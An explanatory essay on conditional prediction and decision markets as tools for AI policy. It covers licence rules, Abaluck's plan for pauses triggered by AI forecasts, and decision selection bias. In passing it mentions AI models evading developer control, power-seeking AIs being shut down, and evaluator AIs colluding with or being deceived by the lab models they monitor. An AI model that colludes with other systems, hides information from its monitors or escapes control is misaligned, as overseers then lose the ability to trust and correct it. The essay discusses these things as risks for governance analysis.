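# Conditional prediction markets for decisions about AI governance and AI risk

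## How a conditional market would price an AI policy

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and nothing when it doesn't, and it trades at 20 cents, people usually read the price as a 20% chance. In a conditional market, trades stand only if a stated condition occurs; otherwise they are void, and the exchange returns the stakes. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 1996 that such bets could inform policy choices. He and others have since applied the idea to AI, where legislators must choose rules against accidents that mostly have not happened yet.

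Suppose a bill in Congress would require a federal licence to start any training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, and legislators want to know whether it would prevent a serious AI incident. Traders can't bet on that question until its terms are defined. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, lists what a conditional question has to specify: the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people that count, and the role the AI model must have played. Here the condition is that Congress enacts the licence rule by the end of 2027. The outcome can be defined with wording from California's law on frontier AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A single incident, anywhere in the world, must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.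 A model trained above the same 10^26 threshold must have contributed materially, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

The incident must occur between January 2028 and December 2030. Without that start date, an incident in 2027 that frightened Congress into passing the rule would count against the rule.

An ordinary prediction market on this incident would give a single price, without separating the case where the rule passes from the case where it fails. A conditional forecast is the probability of the incident given that the rule passes, and a forecaster can give one without betting money. In a conditional market, people bet on that probability. A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one per option, whose prices are used to advise or make the decision. Here it would have one market for passage and one for failure.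 Futarchy is Hanson's name for a form of government in which people vote on goals and use decision markets to choose policies.

### Who gets paid

Say the incident contract trades at 12 cents if the rule passes and at 20 cents if it does not. Each trade has a buyer, who stakes the price, and a seller, who stakes the rest of the dollar.

| What happens | "If the rule passes", at 12 cents | "If the rule fails", at 20 cents |
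|---|---|---|
| Rule passes, incident | Buyer gains 88 cents, seller loses 88 | Void: 20 cents back to buyer, 80 to seller |
| Rule passes, no incident | Buyer loses 12 cents, seller gains 12 | Void: 20 cents back to buyer, 80 to seller |
| Rule fails, incident | Void: 12 cents back to buyer, 88 to seller | Buyer gains 80 cents, seller loses 80 |
| Rule fails, no incident | Void: 12 cents back to buyer, 88 to seller | Buyer loses 20 cents, seller gains 20 |

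If p is the chance that the rule passes and q is the chance of an incident if it does, someone who buys at 12 cents gains 88 cents with probability pq, loses 12 cents with probability p(1 − q), and otherwise breaks even. The expected gain is p(q − 0.12) dollars. Since p doesn't change the sign of that gain, a trader should buy when q is above 12% and sell when it is below, whatever the odds in Congress. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!*, a 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains that because of the refund, traders don't need a view on whether the condition will occur.

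A legislator would conclude from the 8-point gap that the rule cuts the risk from 20% to 12%. If the incident did exactly $1 billion of damage, that reduction would avoid $80 million in expected losses, which the legislator could compare with the cost of licensing. The conclusion does not hold when the vote itself reveals something about the danger that traders did not know, a problem called decision selection bias.

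An ordinary market on the incident would hide the gap between the two conditional prices. With a 5% chance of passage, its price should be 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 20, or 19.6 cents. Someone could still try to estimate the effect from how two ordinary prices move together, as the Marginal Revolution post does for an election. When a scandal raised the chance that the Maine Democrat Graham Platner would drop out from 9% to 96%, the Democrats' chance of winning rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing that 9-point rise by 0.87, the change in his chance of dropping out, suggests that keeping him would lower the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10.3 points. But this estimate works only if the news changed little besides his chance of dropping out, and a decision market would have shown the two conditional prices before any scandal. News big enough to make Congress likely to license AI would probably also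 change what traders think of the danger, so this method looks less reliable for AI rules than for candidates.

### Rules that will probably not pass

The 5% figure is invented but plausible. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. The closest real proposal to the licence rule is a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

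When the rule is unlikely to pass, the correct price stays the same, but traders have much less reason to correct a wrong one. A trader who is sure that the 12-cent contract should cost 15 cents would gain 3 cents, but only if the rule passes. At a 5% chance of passage, her expected profit is 0.15 cents on the 12 cents tied up, a return of 1.25%. If the bill takes a year to die in Congress, a savings account at 4% would have earned her 0.48 cents on the same money. She would need an edge of 9.6 cents to match that, so buying would make sense only if the true figure were at least 21.6%.

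Sellers have even less incentive than buyers, because they stake 88 cents. Even a trader who knew that the rule would make an incident impossible could expect a profit of only 0.6 cents, less than 0.7% of the stake. So the 12-cent price could be wrong by more than the 8-point gap, in either direction, and nobody would have a good financial reason to correct it. On the other contract, a 3-cent edge gives an expected profit of 2.85 cents on a 20-cent stake. A legislator would therefore be comparing a price that traders have some reason to get right with one that they have little reason to correct.

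Contracts on more ambitious policies would be even less attractive to traders. In 2026 two AI forecasting systems, from the companies FutureSearch and Preseen, put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic verification of data centre activity, at 1% and 2.2%. A contract conditional on that treaty would almost certainly be void, so a 3-cent edge on it would have an expected value of only 0.03 or 0.07 cents. The systems may be wrong about the treaty, which is very different from the elections and wars on which people usually test forecasters, but their estimates would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the contract to be attractive.

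*Information Markets*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, proposes one repair: if an agency decides against the policy, traders would receive the market price of their bet as it stood before the decision, instead of a refund. Someone who bought at 9 cents and saw the price rise to 12 would keep the 3-cent gain even if the policy was rejected. Traders could therefore push a price up and collect without any event proving them right, but the article argues that clever market design can rule out such manipulation.

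Another repair is a subsidy. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* describe a market scoring rule, an automatic trading partner that a sponsor funds and that always quotes a price. In the logarithmic version, anyone may move the posted probability from r to r′. The exchange then pays that person b × ln(r′/r) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − r′)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't, where b sets the size of the subsidy. If b is $10,000 and the opening probability is 50%, the sponsor can lose at most about $6,900. A trader who correctly moves the price from 12% to 15% then expects to make about $40 if the licensing rule is certain to pass, but only $2 if it has a 5% chance, which is too little to pay for much research on AI licensing. But the sponsor also pays out only if the licensing rule passes, so it could make b twenty times larger for the same expected cost, provided it can set aside about $139,000.

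### Splitting an asset instead of refunding a bet

A second way to build these contracts uses no refunds. Hanson's *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* shows it in its simplest form, which would let workers insure themselves against sudden mass automation. He suggests a trigger event E in which the labour force participation rate falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, by some date D. Each share of a diversified asset A, such as a global index fund, is split into two pieces. "A if E" becomes a full share if E happens by D and is worthless otherwise, while "A if not E" does the reverse. Workers buy the first piece. Investors who expect E not to happen buy the second, and earn more than they would on a plain share if they are right.

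Whoever holds both pieces holds A for certain, so the prices must satisfy

p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E).

If the pieces together cost less than the share, a trader could profit by buying both and recombining them, and if they cost more, by splitting shares and selling the pieces. Splitting therefore carries no risk for the person doing it, and no insurer has to hold reserves in case everyone claims at once. Hanson estimates that covering a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year.

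He also reads the ratio p(A if E)/p(A) as the chance of the event. That is roughly right, but for AI in particular, the ratio also depends on how rich shareholders would be after the event. If the fund trades at $100 and "A if E" at $4, the ratio is 4%. But if index funds would be worth twice as much in a world where machines do most of the work, a risk-neutral trader would pay $4 even if the chance of that world were only about 2%.

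Hanson complains that he has yet to motivate any of the people who worry about AI to pursue the plan, and he suspects that regulations stand in the way of selling the pieces to workers. One critic objected that a payout does not protect anybody from what mass unemployment might do to society, to which Hanson replied that society would suffer less the more people had cover. (For disasters that might leave money itself useless, he has proposed trading tickets to a refuge.)

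The insurance splits an asset once, by outcome, while a decision market splits it by both policy and outcome. *Policy Markets*, Hanson's web page of April 1996, introduced the idea using the re-election of President Clinton and the chance of war, and the same method works for the licence rule. A dollar is divided into four claims, each paying $1 in one of four cases. At the example's prices, "passes and incident" costs 0.6 cents, "passes and no incident" 4.4 cents, "fails and incident" 19 cents, and "fails and no incident" 76 cents. The conditional price of an incident is the price of the incident claim divided by the total price of the two claims in its branch, which is 0.6/5, or 12%, if the rule passes and 19/95, or 20%, if it fails.

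This construction gives traders a higher return when a policy is improbable. The trader who believes in 15% can now pay 0.6 cents for a claim that she values at 0.75 cents, an expected return of 25% instead of 1.25%, because someone else holds the claims that pay if the rule fails. But her expected gain per contract is still 0.15 cents, and in 95 cases out of 100 she earns nothing from her research. An exchange that quotes prices in whole cents could not display a price of 0.6 cents. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, uses the refund method, marking a void question N/A and reversing the trades. One proposal for the site is to add "N/A shares", which would pay when a question ends that way, so that users could trade on whether the condition fails.

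### Hanson's case for decision markets

Hanson's *My Best Idea* (2026) describes decision markets as a combination of two older ideas: that speculative markets are good at pulling together scattered information, and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a specific decision. Most people who come to prediction markets, he writes, want to bet on the topics pundits discuss, as he did at first. He asked instead where a market could add the most value, and concluded that it was in estimating outcomes given each available choice.

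The licence rule shows what he means. Suppose a legislator thinks licensing is worth adopting if it cuts the risk of an incident by at least five percentage points. She guesses that it would cut the risk by three, so she plans to vote no. A market price of 19.6 cents for the incident might alarm her, but it gives her no reason to change her vote. Conditional prices of 12 cents with licensing and 20 cents without it do give her a reason, if she believes them, because they imply that licensing would cut the risk by eight points.

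Hanson's *Decision Markets for Policy Advice* says that a lack of information is arguably the main cause of bad policy. Pundits have plenty of opinions, but listeners discount them because pundits also have interests. In Hanson's account, a market gives a precise and continuously updated number, people can contribute to it without degrees or a television manner, and anyone who says the number is wrong can be invited to bet. His short manifesto *Futarchy* reports that racetrack odds improve on racetrack experts, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales.

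Those good results come from frequent events that are measured soon afterwards, and none involves a bet that stands only if a government acts. It is also unclear whether ignorance is the main obstacle to better policy, since many policies survive with hardly any experts defending them. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) found that about 90% of the trading on the exchange Kalshi was on sports, and that potential users had not taken up the conditional questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting. Its author used to be Metaculus's chief technology officer and now sells AI forecasts, so he knows the demand at first hand but also has a competing product. Hanson says that organisations have been reluctant to run trials because their decisions are usually quite political, though a few have begun in recent years.

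### Advising, triggering and deciding

How a legislature uses the prices matters as much as how the contracts work. In the mildest use, legislators treat the 12- and 20-cent prices as advice, consider them along with testimony and polling, and vote as they like. Hanson proposed only this advisory use on his 1996 page.

A price can also trigger a rule that legislators have already written. Congress might provide that licensing begins once the price of a contract on an incident without licensing reaches 20 cents. Abaluck would tie oversight to AI-made forecasts in a similar way. Such a trigger responds to the level of danger and needs no estimate of whether licensing would reduce it. But as the price nears 20 cents, licensing becomes likely, and licensing would cancel every contract that assumed it would not happen. Someone who saw the danger early and bought at 15 cents would then get the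 15 cents back but make no profit.

Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise that measure. The measure might start from GDP and add such things as health, leisure and the environment. The price of the incident contract would not be enough to decide on a licence rule, because a rule that prevented accidents but slowed growth could still lower welfare as the representatives had defined it. Hanson has also suggested a version in which legislators still vote on proposals and market prices can only be used to block them.

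Letting the market make the decision changes the incentives that made the 5% rule so hard to price. If the option with the lower incident price won automatically, the licence rule, at 12 cents against 20, would be almost certain to pass. Traders would have a strong reason to get the 12-cent price right but little reason to correct the 20-cent one. Suppose the true risk without the rule were only 10%. A trader who knew this could profit from selling the 20-cent contract only if the rule failed, which would require her and others to sell enough to push the price below 12 cents. If they sold too little, the rule would pass on a false comparison, and the exchange would refund the traders who had kept the price too high.

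## Conditional AI forecasts that have been tried or proposed

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters for conditional forecasts about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe their search for events that would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They defined this as the human population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

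The team interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. Interviewees who already expected disaster sometimes suggested events that would lower it instead. From the interviews the team wrote 75 questions precise enough to settle. One question, on "administrative disempowerment", is whether by 2030 AI systems in some country will have frozen the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or imposed similar restrictions.

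Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question and about 20 minutes on each shortlisted one. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened. On average, they put the probability of extinction at 0.25%. A separate group of 11 experts who worry about AI rated some of the same questions and put it at 16.8%.

### Which answers would change a forecast

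McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her probability of extinction. Write U for extinction, c for the event and r for her current probability of U. The size of a move from r to a new probability q is

KL(q, r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)),

a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average of the two possible moves, weighted by their chances:

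VOI = P(c) · KL(P(U|c), r) + P(not c) · KL(P(U|not c), r).

The team divided this by −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r), the value of an answer that would settle the extinction question. The result is the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove.

One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. To be consistent, they must lower that estimate to about 0.05% if it doesn't happen. The sizes of these two changes are 0.367 and 0.00015, and their probability-weighted average is 0.00198, which is 25% of the maximum of 0.00791.

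That single answer is the main reason the question ranked first among those resolving by 2030. The average across all eight people was 3.55%, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. The top question overall, at 6.34%, was whether AI would kill more than a million people and the world would respond ineffectively. It also ranked first because of one person's strong opinion.

The main result is that the interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms (p = .025). The interview questions were still more informative without the unusual answer, which raises their average from about 0.8% to 1.2%, compared with 0.12% for the popular ones. But the popular questions, on topics such as chess and AI-made films, were easy to beat because nobody had written them as evidence about extinction. The same eight superforecasters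 had helped to choose the shortlist, which probably favoured the interview questions. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but it was not statistically significant with so few answers.

Of the 23 questions that the superforecasters rated, the one closest to a policy was about restrictions on computing power, and it scored 0.13%. A question scores low if people are nearly sure of the answer, so this score doesn't show that the superforecasters thought restrictions would achieve little. A high score doesn't identify a good policy either, because the interviewers never asked whether an event would cause extinction or only accompany it.

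The two groups could draw opposite conclusions from the same event. One question was whether, by 2070, there will still be no AI system that is both highly capable across many subjects and aligned, meaning roughly that it reliably does what its developers intend. If there were no such system, the worried experts would raise their risk estimates by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they took its absence as a sign that nobody had built a system that capable, aligned or not.

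### The same questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus was already running a conditional forecasting contest, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), with one new question a week for 14 months. In August 2024 it added *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions from the study. People could forecast extinction, four of the most informative events, and four conditional pairs. For each pair, they estimated the chance of extinction if an event happens and if it doesn't.

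The institute also put the questions on Manifold. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human…*, the chances of extinction stood as follows in May 2026:

| Event | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developers shut down an AI for seeking power, by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |

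These numbers are inconsistent. The overall chance of extinction must be an average of the two figures in each row, weighted by how likely the event is. It is therefore between 13% and 45% according to the shutdown row, and between 5% and 13% according to the revenue row. Only 13% fits both, and only if a shutdown is impossible and fast revenue growth is certain. Allowing for rounding, the chance of a shutdown could be as high as about 3%. Yet a year earlier, the chance of a shutdown was 66% in a separate Manifold market, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting…*. Combined with the shutdown row, that figure would imply an overall extinction risk of 34%.

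If Manifold voids the branches whose conditions fail, a trader could in principle have profited from this without any opinion about extinction. She would sell both contracts in the shutdown row and buy both in the revenue row. One contract in each row would be void, and the payouts on the other two would cancel whether or not extinction occurred, leaving her the difference between their prices. On contracts paying 100 units, she would make 40 with a shutdown and slow growth, 32 with a shutdown and fast growth, 8 with no shutdown and slow growth, and nothing with no shutdown and fast growth.

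The market appears to have had only two traders, and the reward for a correct bet would have been play money in 2100. Its prices are best read as a couple of people's guesses.

### Signs of danger and policies

Even with thousands of traders, the shutdown prices would be easy to misread. Under the terms of the question, a shutdown counts only after the AI has done something like taking over a bank account, hacking or trying to spread itself. A shutdown can therefore go with higher risk because it reveals a danger that was already there. The prices of 45% and 13% don't establish that shutting down AI systems is dangerous, though a legislator might read them that way. The terms also don't distinguish developers who act voluntarily from those who obey a regulator, so the prices couldn't be used to estimate the value of a power to order shutdowns.

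A reader of the study raised a similar puzzle on the Effective Altruism Forum. Experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely after an early warning as without one, even though a warning might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that a largely overlapping group in another of its projects expected lower risk after warnings that involved mass deaths or great damage. Whether experts expect higher or lower risk after a warning seems to depend on which warning the question describes.

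Another pair of Manifold markets comes closer to comparing policies. If an AI catastrophe occurs before 2050, they put the probability of extinction at 66% with an insufficient response and 4% otherwise. But a panel of experts would judge the response by whether it had noticeably reduced the risk of similar events, and a government can only choose particular measures, which may or may not work.

One Manifold market used a real bill, California's SB 1047, as its condition. The 2024 bill would have placed requirements on developers who trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop…*, traders bet on whether that threshold would rise before 2030. The market's creator promised to void it if the bill failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but in December 2025 the market was still open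 at 53%, and a commenter was asking the moderators to resolve it.

The market wouldn't have helped Newsom much in any case, because it forecast a later change to the law, not harm from AI, and there was no matching contract for the case where the bill failed. While people were trading, legislators also added a $100 million training cost threshold to the definition of a covered model, and the market's creator had to rule that raising either threshold would count.

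Manifold's rules partly explain the delay. In 2024 it announced that creators could no longer void their own markets in most cases, according to a reader who quoted the announcement on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. Some traders had sold at a profit and then lost the gain when a creator voided the market. Manifold's help page said in April 2026 that only moderators and staff can void a market, and that creators should not count on them to do so. When a market is voided, the site takes back profits from earlier sales, which can push a trader's balance below zero.

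Manifold recommended listing all four combinations of condition and outcome as answers to one multiple-choice question, much like splitting a dollar into four claims. The creator of the SB 1047 market disliked this because people would have to weigh the chance that the bill passes. A trader can avoid that with some arithmetic. If the market puts the chance that the threshold rises, given that the bill passes, at 53%, she can buy 47 shares of "passes and threshold rises" and sell 53 shares of "passes and threshold doesn't rise". If prices are consistent, the sale brings in as much as the purchase costs, and she neither gains nor loses if the bill fails.

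### Abaluck's plan for a pause triggered by forecasts

Abaluck, an economist at Yale, wants the forecast chance of a disaster to trigger regulation directly. Existing proposals often require safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, but he worries that tests may miss the ability or find it too late.

A government agency or its contractor would build several AI forecasters, which he calls evaluators, from different companies' models. The evaluators would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI lab. To protect trade secrets, they would run on secure machines without outside connections and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

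Each evaluator would forecast dangerous events over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the lab continued its current and planned work. A rule fixed in advance would combine the forecasts, for instance by taking the highest risk. If the result crossed a threshold, the lab would have to pause development of its most advanced models while people audited their safety. The lab could resume work once the forecast risk of doing so had fallen for a fixed period.

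His worked example concerns a future OpenAI model, GPT-7. The condition is that OpenAI releases it through its general API before June 1, 2028, without stronger biological safeguards such as identity checks for risky queries. The outcome is a biological incident that kills at least a million people worldwide by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial contributing factor.

Abaluck thinks a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, but he leaves the threshold for stopping the release to separate analysis. That threshold is hard to choose because even a 0.1% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, which some regulators would consider unacceptable and others would weigh against the model's medical benefits.

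The example includes only one conditional forecast. A second, for GPT-7 with the safeguards, would give the regulator a comparison and might show that a pause was unnecessary. Abaluck agrees that forecasts of how the risk would change under different rules are more relevant to a decision, but he sets them aside because they depend heavily on the details of each rule. He accepts that his forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which action. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking an AI forecaster the causal question directly, since it has no bet to win by exploiting the wording. That is easy to do, but no later event would show whether the answer was right.

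Abaluck's proposal is also difficult to score, because if a high forecast stops the release of GPT-7, nobody finds out whether the forecast was correct. He would test the evaluators on events that happen often, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. The evaluators might also forecast how much a new model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup on one small task, compared with fourfold for a skilled human. The evaluators would have to match human forecasters before regulators relied on them, and until then superforecasters would supplement their forecasts.

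These tests seem necessary but would leave a large gap, because an evaluator could predict release dates very well and still assign a 3% probability to a pandemic when it should assign 0.3%.

Evaluators might also collude with the models they watch, and labs or models might hide information from evaluators. Abaluck proposes not telling labs which evaluators are in use and punishing deliberate concealment, with penalties up to criminal liability for people. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code.

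### How accurate AI forecasters have become

Abaluck's evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). He found that the best language models had improved since 2024 (p = 0.013) and were about as good as the median member of the public, but still worse than superforecasters.

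Later results suggest that AI has closed most of the remaining gap. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison relied on human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute had already listed the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts.

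A live contest avoids that problem. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

So Abaluck's description of AI as trailing the best humans was out of date within months. It is less clear whether this makes his evaluators trustworthy. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. An AI can therefore do well on such questions by staying close to a good market's price,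 but a regulator asking about GPT-7 and a pandemic would probably have no such price to give it.

Superforecasters may also be the wrong standard for this subject because, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than they have. But evaluators would be able to see inside the labs, unlike the people and bots in these contests. Nobody will know how much that helps until someone runs the tests Abaluck describes.

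### Markets on jobs, wages and AI progress

Abaluck would also give his evaluators market prices, and suggests that labs give employees money that they must trade on internal markets. He cites Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh on funding such markets. They set out a broader plan in Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (2026), and want AI labs, large technology companies and donors to pay for markets on AI's economic effects. Contracts would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and progress on AI benchmarks.

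The sponsors would pay people who improve trading, for instance by posting offers to buy and sell at prices close to each other. Traders would still risk their own money. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh don't know how much sponsorship would be enough, and want to find out by experiment.

None of the contracts is conditional on a policy. They also don't isolate the effect of AI, because a contract on whether AI "caused" something would be impossible to settle. A contract on the number of bookkeepers, for example, would use the annual estimates of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which cover about 830 occupations.

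They hope the prices will help governments plan retraining and unemployment insurance. If a market forecast that bookkeeping jobs would fall by a third, Congress could infer that many people may need help, but not whether a retraining programme would get them back to work. To find that out, Congress would need a decision market on, say, the wages of former bookkeepers. Unlike the extinction contracts on Manifold, that market's contracts could settle within a few years if someone collected the wage data.

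## Whether the price difference measures the policy's effect

Even a decision market with accurate prices can mislead a legislator about what a policy would do. Let C stand for an AI catastrophe. The conditional probability P(C | pause) is the probability of C in worlds where a pause in AI development happens, for whatever reason. P(C | do(pause)) is the probability of C if someone imposes a pause without changing anything that came before. Statisticians write "do" for an intervention of this kind. A legislator deciding whether to impose a pause needs P(C | do(pause)). Critics make this point in response to *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!*, which says that a conditional probability is "exactly what a decision maker needs".

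Suppose that advanced AI is either dangerous or safe, and that traders think the two are equally likely. Officials know more than traders, so they impose a pause in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones. The pause halves the risk in both, from 40% to 20% in a dangerous world and from 4% to 2% in a safe one.

If a pause happens, the chance that the world is dangerous rises to 80%. If no pause happens, it falls to 20%. The correct conditional prices are therefore

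P(C | pause) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

P(C | no pause) = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%.

A legislator who took the gap for an effect would conclude that a pause raises the risk by almost half. But imposing a pause leaves the odds of a dangerous world at 50%, so the figures she needs are

P(C | do(pause)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

P(C | do(no pause)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%.

The market compares two different mixtures of worlds. Without a pause, the worlds that had one would have faced a risk of 32.8%, not 11.2%. This is decision selection bias, and it disappears if traders learn what officials know or if a coin makes the decision:

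| Situation | Price with a pause | Price without |
|---|---|---|
| Officials know more than traders | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| Traders know the world is dangerous | 20% | 40% |
| Traders know the world is safe | 2% | 4% |
| A coin decides | 11% | 22% |

Weaker selection distorts the prices less. If a pause came in 60% of dangerous worlds and 40% of safe ones, the prices would be 12.8% with a pause and 18.4% without one. The difference would have the right sign but only about half the size of the true effect. The sign would be wrong if the split passed about 70 to 30.

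Forecasters do reason like this about real pauses. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* includes an example in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 put the chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster at 62% if the US paused frontier training by law before the end of 2026, and at 8% otherwise. The model gave such a law a 1.5% chance. It reasoned that only a sudden shock could bring the law about, and that the same shock would cause the damage. FutureSearch considers the answer well reasoned but the question bad. Manifold's prices on shutting down a power-seeking AI are also easy to misread as measuring the policy's effect.

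### Dynomight's argument

The best-known critic is the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, who wrote *Prediction market does not imply causation* in 2022. Because trades are refunded if the condition fails, traders can think only about worlds where it holds, and those worlds may differ from the rest in ways that the policy didn't cause. A play-money market at the time put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and an implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the danger of escalation probably explained the gap, but added that a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might have sent tanks too.

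Even with a start date like the licence rule's and traders who understand the policy perfectly, a hidden cause of both the policy and a later catastrophe can distort the price difference. Anders_H's 2015 *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes an election in which everyone knows that the choice of president doesn't affect the chance of a nuclear attack, which is 2/7 either way. The conditional price of an attack is still 1/3 for one candidate and 1/4 for the other, because a foreign dictator's survival affects both the vote and the attack.

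Anders_H thought that an absolute promise to follow the market would solve this problem, because only the prices could then affect the decision. Dynomight disagrees, because prices also carry information. Suppose a regulator approves a project only if the market puts its chance of success above 25%. The price is 30%, and a trader thinks it should be 20%. If she is right, other traders will probably come to agree with her, the price will fall below 25%, and her bet will be refunded. If she is wrong, the bet will stand and she will probably lose. So she doesn't trade, and the price remains too high.

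In 2025 Dynomight turned this into a test with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the one with the higher price and voids the other market. A day before the close, he reveals which kind of coin B is. Someone who pays 90 cents for B collects $1 if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, she gets her 90 cents back, because B's price falls below A's and its market is voided. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that when a user, Bolton Bailey, ran the test, coin B quickly went to 90%.

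That market could still choose correctly, because traders knew the truth about coin B by the time it closed. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which, each day, the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing and the organiser has a 1 in 30 chance of revealing coin B. Either event is equally likely to come first, so the fair price U of coin B satisfies

U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41U),

which gives about 74 cents. If the market closes before the reveal, it picks the worse coin. Here that costs one percentage point, but by the same formula the market would pick coin B even if its chance of heads were only 43%.

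Dynomight also argued that no payout formula can fix the problem as long as bets on a rejected option are void. Two traders might agree about the worlds in which the market chooses a pause but disagree about what a pause would do in the others. They would have reason to make the same bets even though they disagree about the pause's effect.

A stronger criticism, made in January 2026, is that decision markets are parasitic on whatever they govern. For example, if traders believe that only a thriving country would approve a lavish public monument, people with private good news about the economy will buy the contract that pays if the monument is approved. Their buying helps the proposal to pass, which confirms the belief. The traders profit from what they know about the economy, but the public has to pay for a monument that their trades helped to get approved.

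This bias seems less worrying for a pause. Traders who learned of a danger would bid up the contract that pays if a catastrophe follows a pause. If the legislature chooses the option with the lower price, that would make a pause less likely, and the belief that pauses come in dangerous times would become less accurate. The critics' stronger point is that the bias grows when knowledge of the danger is scattered among many people, which is also when a legislature has most to learn from a market.

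### Hanson's replies

Hanson accepts that the bias exists and says he has discussed it since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes a case in which prices lead a company to keep a chief executive it should dismiss. He built it as a worst case, and he thinks such reversals are rare because they need an unlucky relation between the values of the two options. A pause looks like one of these cases, since danger makes both a pause and a catastrophe more likely.

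In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson conceded that both coin tests produce badly biased prices. He attributed the bias to the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides based on that information. He advises avoiding that order.

One way to reduce the bias is to let people who know what the decision makers know trade in the market. In the pause example, their trades would remove it. But an official who held catastrophe contracts would have a serious conflict of interest and might have to trade on classified information. Hanson's alternative is to tell traders what the decision makers know. A government could publish its test results and incident reports, but it would have to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, and anything it withheld could still bias the prices.

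Hanson also wants officials to announce the decision date, read the prices over a short, known period just before it, and pay more for information shortly before that period so that traders reveal anything they were holding back. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would run a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option. That works for the coins, because someone who buys coin B is then betting on a flip today and can't count on a later reveal. For a pause, Congress would nearly always choose to wait, so most bets on the other two options would be void.

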